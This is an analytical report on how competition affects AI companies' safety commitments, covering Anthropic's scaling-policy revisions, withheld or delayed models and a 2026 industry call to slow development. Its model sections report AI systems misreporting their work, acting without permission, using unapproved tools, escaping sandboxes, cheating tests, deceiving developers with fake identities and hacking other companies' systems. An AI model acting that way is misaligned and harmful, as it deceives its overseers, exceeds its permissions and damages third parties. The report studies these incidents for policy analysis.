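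- A competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could adopt it for a similar cost or less, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers the situation Anthropic says it fears, a close race in which at least one company is careless. A single careless competitor cancels the second promise. If every company adopted the same appendix, each could wait for strong evidence that the others were being careful, and all of them might race even though they would rather slow down together. The Conditionally Safe strategy described earlier avoids this problem because it starts by playing Safe.

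Anthropic has updated the policy four times since. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It described that update as mostly a clarification. Another update allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The July update lowered the requirement for sharing fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Version 3.4, still current on 2 December 2026, does not restore the promise to pause.

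### The reasons Anthropic gave

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reports. He saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns, suggesting that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

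This is mainly the replacement argument, since Kaplan said that a pause would do no good, not that it would bankrupt Anthropic. The company was also acting on a forecast, since version 3.0 says that the race the company fears, led by careless developers, "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic gave three further reasons. Washington had turned against regulation, the strongest safeguards were very hard for one company to build alone, and the capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish.

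Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put less weight on recent events. He says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and that its main purpose was to correct design flaws. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached the higher thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought could happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

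Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Everyone knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it was not. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company less honest about danger, especially when falling behind rivals would hurt it.

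### What critics made of the change

GovAI's assessment gives its two authors' own views, which were "rather negative" at first but became more positive. They compared three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and report more about its risks. They preferred the third, partly because relying on the exception would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the danger. They were less worried than others about the lost promise because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

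But they also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own. For example, it could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required board approval for every release above a certain capability. Neither would burden the company much or give a rival the lead. They also argued that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should lobby harder for regulation.

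Amodei admits that the strategy behind the policy, a race to the top, works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the strategy makes rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the acceleration.

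*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawn promise to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all want the same remedy.

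### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision. The clause applies only if a rival has already released a high-risk system. That condition is stricter than the one in Anthropic's 2024 exception, which could apply when a rival was about to pass a threshold.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a broader condition, which can apply even if no rival has released anything dangerous. The company describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

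In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta said it would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic attacks. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model might no longer do so uniquely. The framework has no separate exception for competitors, but this definition of danger has a similar effect, because a rival's careless release could lower Meta's standard without anyone at Meta deciding to lower it.

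No company has been documented using one of these clauses. Anthropic considered relying on its exception but rewrote the policy instead. Karnofsky had doubted that invoking the exception would alarm anyone. He expected other companies to conclude that they could drop such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, but Google DeepMind or Meta could use its own clause without outsiders noticing.

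### Less time to test models

In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its models, and less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

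Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks, but they mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of. The comparison also rests on anonymous accounts of a few models, so it does not show that every tester had less time or that the whole industry made similar cuts.

Anthropic gave a different reason for testing less often. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months of accumulated improvements to six, though a large increase in effective computing power would still require one sooner. It said the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

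Version 3.0 sets no minimum testing period before a release. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, but those reports do not accompany each new model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and assessed models as they stood on 15 July, almost four months earlier. Anthropic's documentation for its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated four days after the review. This schedule gives outside reviewers time to work carefully, but they finish too late to affect the release of the models they examined.

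### Whether competition forced the change

Anthropic's share of business customers was growing fast when the company withdrew the promise, so it was not losing to its rivals. Commercial pressure can still affect a company that is doing well, as it may have affected credit rating agencies during a boom. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted, a week before the revision, that his company struggled to balance safety with profits.

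The Pentagon dispute probably did not cause the change, even though version 3.0 took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Karnofsky had wanted the change for a year, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had set at least one of the new policy's goals by 19 February. The Pentagon's demands also did not concern a promise to pause training. The wider political climate matters more, because Anthropic had hoped that by the time it needed the strongest safeguards, governments would require them of everyone.

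A company without rivals would also struggle to protect its models from state-backed hackers, but it could wait until it had solved the problem. Competition meant that Anthropic would lose ground to rivals by waiting, which it also considered dangerous, so a technical obstacle became a reason to withdraw the promise. Karnofsky accepts that slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry did the same, but he doubts that it would, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

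Anthropic's old promise does not seem to have stopped any model, since the company's list of what the policy achieved mentions no model that was stopped or delayed. The policy did lead Anthropic to build better filters, and Karnofsky doubts they would have become as hard to evade without it. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution.

Even then, Anthropic changed the rules shortly before they applied. On 14 May 2025 it dropped the requirement that the ASL-3 security standard protect against technically sophisticated employees. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from users getting around the filters, so such employees made little difference to the risk. Karnofsky says protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Neither cites a rival's behaviour in explaining the change, although a company under less pressure to release models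 might have had more time.

By November 2026, keeping the old promise might have become very expensive. Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 itself did not seem to have met the threshold.

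According to Karnofsky, the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed the comparable threshold. The new policy requires it to pursue ambitious security projects, monitor its own AI development closely and publish its findings, but lets it keep training. Anthropic may therefore have withdrawn the promise about nine months before it would have mattered. This is uncertain because the company has revised the threshold twice since February, and the old threshold referred to what a single model could do.

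The threshold is also extremely hard to measure. Anthropic now counts progress as dramatically faster if one year brings as much as two normally would. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. AI must also plausibly have caused much of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

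Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. If a promise to pause depends on whether a disputed estimate reaches 2, a company that would lose money by pausing has a strong reason to settle on a lower figure.

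If a similar company had made the same promise, faced the same rivals and kept it, that would be good evidence that competition did not force the change. No frontier company provides a clean comparison. OpenAI moved in the same direction as Anthropic when it added its clause, which is consistent with both responding to competition. But OpenAI may also have learned from Anthropic's 2024 exception, or concluded separately that its original rules were too rigid.

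Anthropic has kept some of its less demanding promises. Its bug bounty programme pays outsiders to find ways past its biological weapons filters, and it set a goal of building an automated system at least as good at this as all the programme's participants. In October 2026 it said it had met the goal, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal did not require it to delay a model.

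Anthropic's pause in November is more informative because the company had not promised one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the closest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up half of Anthropic's lead.

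Nolan adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in previous months. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors value caution, because it could reflect other news, including rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

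Competition had not eased since February, yet Anthropic found it could accept a short delay whose length it controlled. The old policy could have required a pause of several years, and Anthropic might never have met the conditions for ending it. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also proposed a law that would make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

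## Capabilities that companies withheld or delayed

AI companies have held back finished models and popular features. Most delays lasted weeks or months, and a rival often offered something similar before the delay ended. None of the best-known delays put a company out of business, though Google's caution helped OpenAI take the lead in chatbots.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

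The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission. It also sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

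Customers dislike both faults, because a business that leaves an AI agent working overnight needs a truthful account in the morning and doesn't want the agent to have used unapproved services. Releasing the model might have damaged OpenAI's reputation with its customers, so withholding it was partly ordinary quality control. A company makes a clearer sacrifice when it withholds something its customers would have liked.

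OpenAI also had new products to sell, so skipping one upgrade cost it less. Its current model, GPT-6 Astra, was only weeks old, having launched at the start of September. OpenAI had also launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before it scrapped GPT-6.1, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Few businesses seem to have switched immediately, since OpenAI's adoption share in Ramp's data did not change between September and October. Heavy users could still have moved some of their work elsewhere without cancelling.

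Anyone who wanted a stronger coding assistant than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that month could get one from a competitor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%, according to figures that the Chinese company Moonshot published in October. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how GPT-6.1 would have compared.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety documentation for the next version, on 17 November. If it released GPT-6.2 Astra that day, customers got their upgrade 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1. OpenAI had said it would build future versions on the same base model, so it did not have to start again. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases.

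Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Anthropic might take advantage of the delay, and Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have strong reasons to ignore safety concerns as they try to catch up. He expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt. But investors had been reacting badly to news about AI safety, so the announcement would have been an odd way to impress them.

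### The earlier delay to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after a delay. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It expanded its tests and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

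A model at the critical level can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another test, it found and used two unreported flaws.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, then resumed smaller work under tighter controls. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

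Anthropic did not slow down in response to OpenAI's pause. Days before the pause was announced, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so OpenAI risked falling behind when investors were watching closely. Anthropic delayed a training run of its own in November, three months after OpenAI's pause, but gave different reasons.

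OpenAI used the time to make measurable improvements. When it tested attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models extremely difficult hacking tasks with an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none.

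Jackson reports that in simulations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and added malicious code to open software projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The delay improved results on OpenAI's own tests, but the institute's simulations still found unauthorised attacks.

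OpenAI's new safety monitoring was also expected to add about 20% to the computing power it uses in development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, and a spokesperson said customers would not pay for it directly. If its computing power were fixed, OpenAI would have to do about 17% less development. But if its computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes for the industry, it would make up the difference in about seven weeks. A company whose computing power is growing quickly can therefore take this kind of precaution more easily than one whose computing power is fixed.

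Restraint can also inconvenience customers. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone can download and run them. Once a model is published, Moonshot cannot recall it or monitor how people use it, so what the company leaves out of training matters more. In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data.

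Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, which asks models to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

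The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved almost two and a half times as many tasks as Kimi K3. Without the cuts, the upgrade would have raised the share of tasks solved by 57 percentage points. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of that gain.

The replacement argument fits this case well, because an attacker looking for a free model could already use DeepSeek's, which did slightly better on the test than the Kimi model Moonshot released. However, Moonshot aimed to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and by its own figures it succeeded. If DeepSeek followed the same policy, open models would get better at hacking more slowly, but neither company can achieve that alone. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can also train a downloaded model on the material that its maker left out.

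Moonshot does not seem to have given up much performance in other areas. It reported that its model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, the model led all open-weight models on 3 December on the Progress Index, which is run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Hacking is a small part of what most customers want, so removing some of that ability hurts a company less than slowing the model's general progress would. Businesses that wanted the model to test their own defences would lose more than most customers.

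Safety was probably not Moonshot's only motive, since the company also had good political reasons to look careful. Kimi K3 had attracted scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A month earlier, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) also links the decision to growing fear of AI-assisted hacking.

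Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the cuts unusually frank but points out that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report. Outsiders could test the released model once its weights were public, but they still cannot check the 90.5% figure because Moonshot did not release that version.

OpenAI had faced the same problem with its own open model in July 2025, when it delayed the release for the second time in about four weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted more safety tests because the weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out, as Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model* reports. Moonshot introduced Kimi K2 that same week, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Developers therefore had a strong open model from a Chinese company before OpenAI released its own in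 early August.

### Limits on Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. This restraint can be useful even if competitors soon catch up. If a rival takes five months to build an equally capable model, defenders have five months to repair their systems. The benefit depends on how fast they work and whether organisations without access receive the repairs.

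OpenAI reached its own critical threshold by September. No published common test shows when, or whether, it matched the April version of Mythos, so five months is only a rough estimate of Anthropic's lead. OpenAI also chose a narrower restriction. It sold GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers but limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later.

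The two leading companies both restricted their most dangerous hacking tools, though no rule required it. This gives some support to the idea of a race to the top. But OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards for a critical model, so OpenAI might have limited access regardless of what Anthropic did. Meanwhile, Moonshot and DeepSeek were releasing open models with no access limits. Moonshot says its model is still behind the best closed ones, but the jump from 33.3% to 81% between two versions suggests that restricting access protects defenders only temporarily.

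Anthropic gave up sales to everyone it excluded, though Axios found no clear sign that its revenue suffered. Limiting access may also have made the model more attractive, since government agencies sought access while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems. A company that lacks the computing power to serve every customer has another reason to limit access to its largest model.

Restricting access can also lead to a separate product. On 5 November, two months after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a cybersecurity agent called GPT-6 Cyber, which appears on its *Safety* news page. A company that sells a dangerous ability only to customers it has checked may keep much of the revenue. Slowing research offers no such compromise, because a company cannot sell a model it has not built, even to those customers.

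### Erotic chats, advertisements and companions for teenagers

Product features offer a better comparison, because competing companies have made different choices about the same feature.

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for age-verified adults. OpenAI postponed the feature, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Its age checks made too many mistakes, and advisers warned that the chatbot could become a "suicide coach", according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). Investors and staff also thought the company had better things to work on. Because OpenAI had both safety and business reasons to shelve the feature, nobody can tell whether the safety concerns alone would have been enough.

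xAI, a rival, had offered a similar product since July 2025, a flirtatious animated companion called Ani in its Grok app. In January 2026 Grok caused an international scandal when users had it produce sexualised images of real people, including children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. OpenAI avoided the risk of a comparable scandal over its adult feature. It also had no obvious loss of users, since ChatGPT was still far ahead of other assistants in Zou's June survey. The scandal did not ruin xAI, which went on to win business customers quickly. Businesses that buy a coding tool may not care what the same company offers consumers.

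In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements for some ChatGPT users in the US, while Anthropic promised to keep them out of Claude and ran Super Bowl commercials mocking the idea. Users in Zou's choice experiment were willing to pay for answers without sponsored content. But many people use ChatGPT without paying, and OpenAI can earn money from them through advertisements. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so it gave up much less than OpenAI would have by making the same promise.

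Anthropic's ad campaign also makes the effect of the Pentagon dispute harder to measure. Claude reached the top of the US app charts at the end of February, three weeks after the Super Bowl. Some new users may have come because of the commercials, or because the commercials and the dispute together kept Claude in the news.

Companion chatbots for minors show how lawsuits and laws can make restraint the cheaper option. Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, and many teenagers did so for hours. After families sued over the deaths of teenagers who had used its chatbots, the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters two months later. OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers but added protections, and announced more in October 2026.

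Character.AI said that fewer than one in ten of its users were under 18, so it lost a limited part of its audience and avoided further legal claims from the users most likely to bring them. Some of those teenagers could take the same conversations to a general chatbot. They are likely to do so, but ChatGPT would not fully replace Character.AI because it is not designed around romantic or dramatic characters. A California law that took effect in January 2026 addresses this by setting safety requirements for every company that offers companion chatbots in the state. Companies must remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, and must take steps to keep sexually explicit images from them.

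The people at risk in these disputes were mostly users or their children, so users could pressure the companies in ways that outsiders cannot.

### Restraint before ChatGPT

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it for spam, fake news and impersonation, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

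Two recent graduates replicated the full GPT-2 model and published it in August 2019, using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing and ending OpenAI's lead after six months. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that people were misusing the versions already available, so the danger was probably smaller than it had feared. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the risk for publicity. OpenAI was not yet selling its models, so it had no customers to lose, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it during the staged release.

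Google lost much more by being cautious. In May 2021 it demonstrated LaMDA, a model built for conversation, but did not release it to the public. The company worried that LaMDA would give false or offensive answers, which would have damaged Google's reputation more than an unknown start-up's. Google also had a commercial reason to withhold it, because most of its money came from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot might replace those results.

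Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the researchers behind LaMDA, left Google in 2021, frustrated that it would not release their chatbot, and founded Character.AI. Google's restraint thus helped create a less cautious competitor, whose companion characters later led to lawsuits involving teenagers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The loss came from Google's hurried response, but Google was hurrying because it had waited. In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back.

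Google lost first place in a new market, which matters a great deal to investors, but it did not fail. It remains a frontier AI company with an enormous search business, and its Gemini came second to ChatGPT in Zou's survey. A start-up without another source of revenue might not have had time to recover.

Anthropic held back its first Claude model, partly to avoid setting off a race. Amodei says the delay lasted about six months. Claude became available in March 2023, so Anthropic could presumably have launched it around September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, so Anthropic's wait postponed the chatbot boom by less than three months, and OpenAI became the company most associated with it.

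Anthropic recovered from the damage, and by April 2026 it had overtaken OpenAI among the businesses in Ramp's data. It made up for its restraint in 2022 by doing fast research afterwards and building better products for businesses. If it had kept releasing each model six months late, it might never have caught up.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the company held back | Whether a rival supplied it | Known cost to the company |
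|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full model, almost nine months | Yes, a copy after six months | Accusations of hype |
| LaMDA, 2021–23 | Public chatbot, almost two years | Yes, OpenAI | The lead in chatbots and two leading researchers |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Release, about six months | Yes, OpenAI | Early customers and publicity |
| OpenAI's open model, 2025 | Release, several weeks | Yes, Moonshot | None visible |
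| Under-18s on Character.AI, from 2025 | Open-ended chats | Partly, general chatbots | Under a tenth of users |
| Advertisements in Claude, 2026 | A source of revenue | Yes, OpenAI shows them | Forgone advertising revenue |
| Erotic chats in ChatGPT, 2026 | Feature, indefinitely | Yes, xAI | None visible |
| Mythos, from April 2026 | General access | Partly, OpenAI by September | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Some training and release, several weeks | Unknown | About 20% more computing power in development |
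| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release, replaced after seven weeks | Partly, other strong coding models | Threats to switch to Anthropic |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Some hacking ability | Yes, DeepSeek | None visible |

These cases probably make restraint look easier than it usually is. A company is more likely to hold back when it has a recent model to sell or a comfortable lead, or when few customers need the withheld feature. OpenAI was already selling all the GPT-6 models when it scrapped GPT-6.1. A company about to lose its largest customer might have released the same model with a warning. A small company that held back and then went bankrupt would also attract much less attention than Google or OpenAI.

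Other costs and benefits never become public, because people outside a company usually can't see its cancelled projects or the internal arguments about why they ended. OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 only after a newspaper reported it, and companies may drop other models for safety reasons without telling anyone. They may also describe an ordinary delay as a safety decision because that sounds better than admitting that a product was late or too expensive to run.

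The cases also provide little evidence about long pauses. Apart from LaMDA, the delayed models that companies eventually released were at most nine months late, and the recent delays lasted weeks. In Gan's model, even a month's delay by all three companies lowers the probability of catastrophe only slightly. A delay of a few weeks by one company would lower it less, unless the company used the time to fix a particular fault, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-6 Astra.

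Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies could collect better evidence. They could record every release that a company delayed, changed or abandoned, including decisions it never made public, along with the reasons its staff gave at the time. They could also compare releases that the company stopped with similar ones it allowed, and check whether it became less willing to stop a model when a rival was about to launch.

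## The joint call for slower development in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had let in outside evaluators and Anthropic had postponed a training run, but the industry still had no common limit on the speed of development.

### From June to September

In June, Anthropic had said it would expect to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. Its models were already writing most of the code added to its codebase, according to Nolan, and the company warned that the world had no tools to control this acceleration.

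Staff at several companies made the same complaint on 28 July in the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later if they had to, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause.

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning. With elections 51 days away, members of Congress were begging the House speaker to stay in session and act on AI.

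Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order of events on Saturday 12 September, in US Eastern time:

- 10 a.m. Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must pace AI development.
- 11 a.m. Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right". He had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.
- 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".
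- 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed work.

In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Staying private could make restraint easier, because a listed company has to explain product delays to public shareholders. But OpenAI's private investors also expect a return, and a company can postpone a share sale for financial reasons. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November.

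Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI.

### What Amodei proposed

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei thought a more capable group of agents that was equally hard to control might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

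He saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing, as he uses the word, allows training to continue, and outsiders would confirm that companies had taken enough time to make each model safe.

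Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so that rivals and the public could trust its claims about what it was doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

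Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A joint commitment to test models before release would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

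Until China agrees, Amodei writes, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. In November he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, but he wants one to two years of extra time. Using the entire lead would therefore provide at most the lower end of what he thinks is needed. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead, which is one reason he also supports limits on chip exports.

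### Sincere warning or bid for protection

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for example by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete.

Sacks was right that companies can slow down without a law. But his test cannot distinguish a company that is bluffing from one in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would ask for a common rule and keep racing until they got it. Martin thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He also cites the stock market as a reason not to slow down, and AI stocks fell in the week after the call.

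In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was beating OpenAI, preparing to sell shares, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

Whether a slowdown would protect Anthropic from competition depends on the rule. If every developer had to pay for expensive audits, start-ups would suffer most. If only the most capable models were delayed, the leader would be held back first and its rivals could catch up. Amodei's September plan applies to frontier companies, so small companies are exempt until they reach the frontier. It would therefore do little to keep newcomers out of the wider AI business, but it could still make joining the leading group more expensive.

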